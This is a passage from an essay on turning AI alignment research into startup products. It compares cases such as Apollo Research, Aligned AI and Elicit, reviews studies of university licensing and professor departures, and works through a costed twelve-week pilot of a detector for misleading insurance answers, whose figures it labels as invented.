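| Apollo Research | Skill at testing for scheming | Contracts, conversion to a company, staff inside OpenAI | Yes | Frontier developers, for tests before release | Nothing obvious so far | Regular use of its evaluations |
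| Aligned AI | An algorithm that stayed private | Founders' own company | Yes | Angel investors, with no named customer | The promised public testing | Tried, by its own staff |
| Conjecture | A proposed design | Founders' own company, published posts | Yes | No named buyer | Its earlier focus on interpretability | Known |

### Patterns and exceptions

Customers mostly paid to solve a problem they already had, such as leaked data or slow literature reviews. Apollo's evaluations are the exception, because frontier developers commissioned tests for the behaviour its researchers had set out to study. But few companies need such tests, and Apollo built its first product for a larger market.

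In most cases the method stayed with its inventors or with researchers from the same field. Preference-based training spread furthest without them. Researchers at Stanford had reduced it to a short formula, the data came in ordinary files, and engineers could read the model's answers to see whether they had improved. Few alignment methods have all these advantages. Aligned AI and Conjecture both had the inventors in the company, and that was not enough.

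The work people left behind usually addressed a problem that customers could not yet see. Ought's experiments with human judges are the clearest example. But Elicit kept some of the original idea. Ought had described the product's design as an implementation of factored cognition, and in May 2026 Elicit announced that its systematic review tool was traceable and auditable at every step. Elicit had also reported more than 500 conversations with leading pharmaceutical companies. These companies may want visible steps because they have to justify their conclusions to others, so an alignment idea can survive in a product if customers need it for a different reason.

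Outsiders tested the methods whose inventors released working code, and sometimes found mistakes. No outsiders tested Aligned AI's algorithm or Conjecture's design. Secrecy may not be the reason these two got less far, because Aligned AI also had very little money and Conjecture was proposing something much harder to build.

None of the seven organisations or groups of developers has an independent comparison showing that customers suffered less harm. The best results come from the people who built the method, and most sales information comes from the sellers or their investors.

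The cases are also a poor sample. There are only six, and most involve companies that raised money and left a public record. A researcher who failed to find a first customer and went back to the university would probably not have left one. Suppose that 80 of 100 teams take the inventors into the company and 8 of those teams succeed, while 2 of the other 20 succeed. The success rate is 10% in both groups, but somebody who looked only at the ten successes would find inventors in 80% of them and might conclude that including the inventors makes a company more likely to succeed. No one knows, either, what would have happened if Ought had kept Elicit within the nonprofit or Aligned AI had published its algorithm.

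### Evidence from other university inventions

In *Proofs and Prototypes for Sale*, the economists Jensen and Thursby (2001) surveyed the technology transfer offices of 62 American research universities about the inventions they licensed to companies from 1991 to 1995. Only 12% of the inventions were ready for practical or commercial use, while 48% were proofs of concept without a prototype and 29% had only a laboratory-scale prototype. The offices thought that 71% needed the inventor's help to succeed commercially.

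These are estimates by people who arrange licences, not measurements of later outcomes. Software also looks like an exception, because most of the inventions that were ready for use were software or laboratory reagents. But finished alignment software can still need work before it is ready to use as a safety measure, as the insurance startup found with its deception probe.

Jensen and Thursby also explain why an inventor may not help. In their model, she receives a share of the licence income and chooses how much effort, e, to put into further development. She tries to maximise

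p(e) × U(income if the product succeeds) + (1 − p(e)) × U(income if it fails) − V(e)

where p(e) is the chance of success, U is how much she values the income, and V(e) is what the effort costs her. A fixed fee adds the same amount to her income whether or not the product succeeds, so it gives her no reason to work harder.

Inventors in the survey received 40% of net licence revenue on average. At that rate, if a company pays a fixed $50,000, the inventor gets $20,000 whether or not she helps. If the company instead pays $200,000 only when the product succeeds, her share is $80,000. If her help raises the chance of success from 5% to 35%, it adds 30% of $80,000, or $24,000, to her expected income. Royalties or shares can therefore give an inventor a reason to help that a fixed fee does not. An open-source method usually brings in no royalties, so a startup that needs the inventor's help has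 to offer shares or paid consulting, or rely on her wish to see the method used.

*Engaging the inventor* (Agrawal, 2006) examined 124 licence agreements for MIT inventions to see whether the inventor's help mattered. About a third of the companies had not engaged the inventor. Those that did were more likely to commercialise the invention and had greater success with it, even after Agrawal controlled for other differences. However, companies may have engaged the inventor more often for inventions that already looked promising.

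Agrawal argues that much of what inventors know is "latent", meaning they could write it down but have not. For software, this might include settings that failed or the number of false alarms on ordinary data. Researchers can help every reader by publishing this once. A startup may still need the researcher for tacit knowledge, which is harder to write down.

Licensing is only a small part of how universities pass on knowledge. In *Putting patents in context* (Agrawal and Henderson, 2009), most of the MIT faculty surveyed estimated that patents accounted for less than 10% of the knowledge that left their laboratories. Knowledge can also reach industry through open publication much faster than older studies suggest. Jensen and Thursby cite two studies that found average delays of seven and 20 years between academic research and its use in industry, but Hugging Face published a model trained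 with DPO five months after the Stanford paper.

The third study concerns AI itself. Gofman and Jin (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, found 211 AI professors at North American universities who had left for industry, wholly or partly, between 2004 and 2018. They compared these departures with the later careers of graduates from 84 universities. Of these graduates, 504 had founded 432 AI startups.

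The damage came from the loss of tenured professors and appeared among students who graduated four to six years later. When the yearly share of AI professors who left with tenure was 1.2 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher, these students raised about 20% less early funding for their AI startups, or $1.66 million less on average. There were also nearly 5% fewer founders. The effect was stronger when the departing professors worked on deep learning, then the newest and most specialised part of the field.

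Gofman and Jin think the students started fewer companies because they had learned less about AI, but they also tested other explanations. Graduates who founded other kinds of information-technology company showed no similar decline, so a general problem at the university is unlikely. The number of new doctoral students with prestigious AI fellowships did not fall either, which suggests that the best applicants had not gone elsewhere. If professors had taken their best students with them, departures shortly before graduation should have had the largest effect, but their effect was smaller.

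The study is observational, and it measures whether founders raised money, not whether their products worked. But it suggests that open publication doesn't fully replace a teacher, since students could already read papers and download AI software for free, and losing professors apparently still mattered. Alignment may be more vulnerable to such losses because fewer people can teach it.

### What researchers and universities can do

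Researchers can release a tool that an engineer can install and run on a small example within an hour, along with the settings they used and a list of what failed. A startup can then use their work without a meeting. The best evidence for this is the Zephyr release, which included this kind of information. A release also lets others correct the inventors, as happened with circuit breakers.

A paper on a safety method should report not only accuracy on a test set but also how the method would behave in a product, including the number of false alarms per 10,000 ordinary requests at several thresholds, the added delay and the price. An engineer can decide in a few minutes whether to try a detector after reading that it flags 200 of every 10,000 sound answers, adds two seconds and costs half a cent per answer.

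This might take the researchers a month, plus time to answer questions afterwards, and it would earn them little academic credit. Publishing everything can also be dangerous if the method is an attack. Gray Swan restricts its working attacks, which is a reasonable compromise in such cases.

Universities can help by granting licences quickly. If a startup has funding for 12 months and spends four of them negotiating, it loses a third of its time before the work starts. A working group at MIT recommended standard licence and option agreements to reduce costs for startups. An option lets a company test an invention before deciding whether to license it on agreed terms, which suits a method that may not work in the product. The recommendation is not evidence that companies with standard agreements do better.

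Jensen and Thursby's survey suggests that universities would seldom lose much by haggling less. Only 22% of licences drew bids from more than one company, and each university's five most lucrative inventions earned, on average, 78% of its licence revenue. A standard contract might underprice a rare valuable invention, but the university could protect itself with a small royalty that applies only once sales pass $1 million. The startup should also check who owns the code, since 48% of the university licensing offices surveyed said inventors kept the rights to copyrightable work, which can include software. If the code already has a suitable open-source licence, the startup may not need to negotiate.

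Leave lets a researcher work inside a company without giving up a university post. In Northeastern University's *From Theory to Real-World Impact* (2026), a professor describes consulting for PredictAP, a startup that automates invoice processing. The professor did not expect to learn anything fundamentally new, but after 100 hours of sponsored consulting found the problem much harder than reading text from images, because each customer had its own rules, which were often incomplete and kept changing. The professor then spent the 2022–23 sabbatical working there full-time and learned how experienced engineers build software that others can maintain.

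This is one person's account, it does not concern alignment, and it covers the professor's gains in more detail than the company's. The professor also suggests waiting until after tenure, which excludes many of the people with the newest skills. A university that wants junior researchers to do this could stop the tenure clock while they are away and count a widely used tool as research output.

Gofman and Jin's findings are a reason to prefer leave to resignation, but they do not show that leave is harmless. Of the 211 professors they counted as leaving, 70 had kept a university affiliation. Universities can limit the loss by hiring someone to teach the missing courses. The evidence about research is somewhat reassuring. Reinmuth (2025), in *Striking the Balance*, found that licensing an invention increased the number of papers that Stanford scientists published. Stanford University (2025)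 puts the sample at about 2,700 inventors and reports that contacts in industry also gave them ideas for new projects. But a scientist could publish more papers while moving towards commercial topics, so this does not rule out mission drift.

### What startups and funders can do

A startup can host a researcher for a few weeks, ideally one who helped develop the method. The researcher sees the product's real data and notices problems that the engineers would not recognise, while the engineers learn which results to trust. Collins's study of lasers and Agrawal's study of licences support this, though neither involved alignment software. At an assumed $800 a day, two days a week for 12 weeks would cost $19,200. An employee should work alongside the researcher throughout, so that someone at the startup understands the tool after the researcher leaves.

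The startup and the researcher should agree in advance on what the researcher can publish. One fair arrangement would let the startup remove customers' data and delay publication by 60 days, but not suppress a bad result. Otherwise the researcher risks spending three months on work that is never published, and other companies may repeat the failure.

The startup should also write down what would count as success before it sees any results. In Ought's film-review experiment, accuracy depended heavily on which rule Ought chose after seeing the data. A founder who has already paid for a pilot will be tempted to choose the most flattering rule. Committing to a rule in advance may lead the startup to abandon a method that needed only a small change. It can reduce this risk by allowing one round of changes and testing the revised method on data it has not used before.

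A fixed rule should not stop people from raising unexpected concerns like those OpenAI's testers raised about GPT-4o. The startup could let any employee pause the pilot by describing a specific bad answer, even if every metric is within its limit.

Funders can pay for the work needed to turn a paper's method into a product, such as testing it on messy data, writing installation instructions, and updating the code when models change. A single startup has no reason to do this work for its competitors. An engineer earning $150,000 a year could spend six months on it for $75,000. If 20 startups would otherwise each spend six weeks of an engineer's time on the same problems, the grant would save them about $346,000 in total.

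The grant would be wasted if nobody wanted the tool, so a funder could release half the money at the start and the rest after two companies had run the tool on their own data. The funder should pay the second half even if the companies found that the method didn't work, because that result would save others the trouble of trying it. There is good evidence that university inventions often need more development, but none of the three licensing and startup studies tests whether such grants lead to more successful products.

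### A twelve-week pilot

The insurance startup that gave up on its probe could use these practices to try a different method. It has ten employees, and its assistant answers 12,000 questions a week. About one answer in 200 misstates what a policy covers. A university group has published a detector that compares each answer with the policy and flags statements the policy does not support. The detector needs only text, so it works even with a rented model. One of the detector's developers agrees to help for two days a week. All the figures in this example are invented.

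Before looking at any scores, the team decides that the detector must catch at least half of the misleading answers. Staff can check 150 flagged answers a week, so a detector that flags more than that would be useless. With these limits set, the team knows when to stop at each step.

| Weeks | What the detector does | The team stops if |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Scores old answers | It catches fewer than half of the known misleading answers, or would flag more than 150 answers a week |
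| 5–8 | Scores all live answers, but nobody acts on the scores | It flags more than 150 answers a week on average, fewer than one flag in five is correct, or it adds more than half a second |
| 9–12 | Holds flagged answers for staff to check, in 10% of conversations | More than one in five customers with a held answer gives up, or anyone with an emergency waits more than ten minutes |

The team starts with 80 old answers that proved wrong after customers complained. It also reads 2,000 randomly chosen answers, which takes 50 hours, and finds that 1,990 are sound. It uses half of each set to adjust the detector and keeps the other half for the test.

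At the paper's threshold, the detector flags 4% of sound answers, which would be about 480 false alarms a week. The visiting researcher reads a few dozen of the false alarms and sees that most quote an exclusion, a part of the policy that lists what it does not cover. The detector was treating these as contradictions. She adds examples of exclusions to the training data and raises the threshold. The detector then catches 26 of the 40 misleading answers in the test and flags 8 of the 995 sound ones.

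At these rates, the startup can expect each week

65% × 60 misleading answers = 39 correct flags

0.8% × 11,940 sound answers = about 96 false alarms

The total of 135 is below the limit, so the team continues. But eight false alarms are too few for a precise estimate, and the true weekly number could be between about 50 and 190. Customers may also complain most about obvious mistakes, which would make the 40 test cases too easy.

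In weeks 5 to 8, the detector scores 48,000 live answers and flags 560, or 140 a week. Staff find that 140 of the 560 flags, or one in four, are correct. They also read 2,000 unflagged answers and find four misleading ones. At that rate, the detector missed about 95 misleading answers among the 47,440 it did not flag, so it caught roughly 140 of 235, or 60%. Because the sample contained only four misses, the true share could be anywhere from 37% to 84%. The detector adds 0.3 seconds. These estimates meet the team's conditions, but if there had been 300 flags a week, the team could have ended the pilot without any customer having noticed it.

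In weeks 9 to 12, staff check flagged answers before customers see them, in a randomly chosen tenth of conversations. This shows how customers react to the wait and whether staff can correct the answers quickly. Staff check only about 14 answers a week, too few to improve the accuracy estimate much. Over the four weeks, 6 of the 56 customers with held answers give up, and nobody with an emergency has a long wait, so the startup can extend the detector to all its traffic.

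The startup should also check that the pilot is worth the money. One engineer's time for 12 weeks costs about $34,600, the researcher $19,200, and 131 hours of reading answers at $40 an hour about $5,200, for a total of roughly $59,000. In full use, the detector would catch about 35 misleading answers a week, and checking 140 flags at three minutes each would cost $280. If a misleading answer costs the startup an average of $50 in complaints and refunds, the detector would save $1,750 a week, or $1,470 after the cost of checking. The startup would then recover the cost of the pilot in about 40 weeks, so one with six months of money left should probably not begin.

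By then the detector would be in regular use, but nobody would have shown that customers received fewer misleading answers. To test this, the startup could use the detector in half of its conversations and ask reviewers who do not know which half is which to read the answers customers received. If the detector prevents 60% of misleading answers, about 6,200 answers from each half would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Reading them would take 310 hours and cost $12,400, much less than the pilot. A funder could reasonably pay for this, because every other startup considering the detector would benefit from the result.
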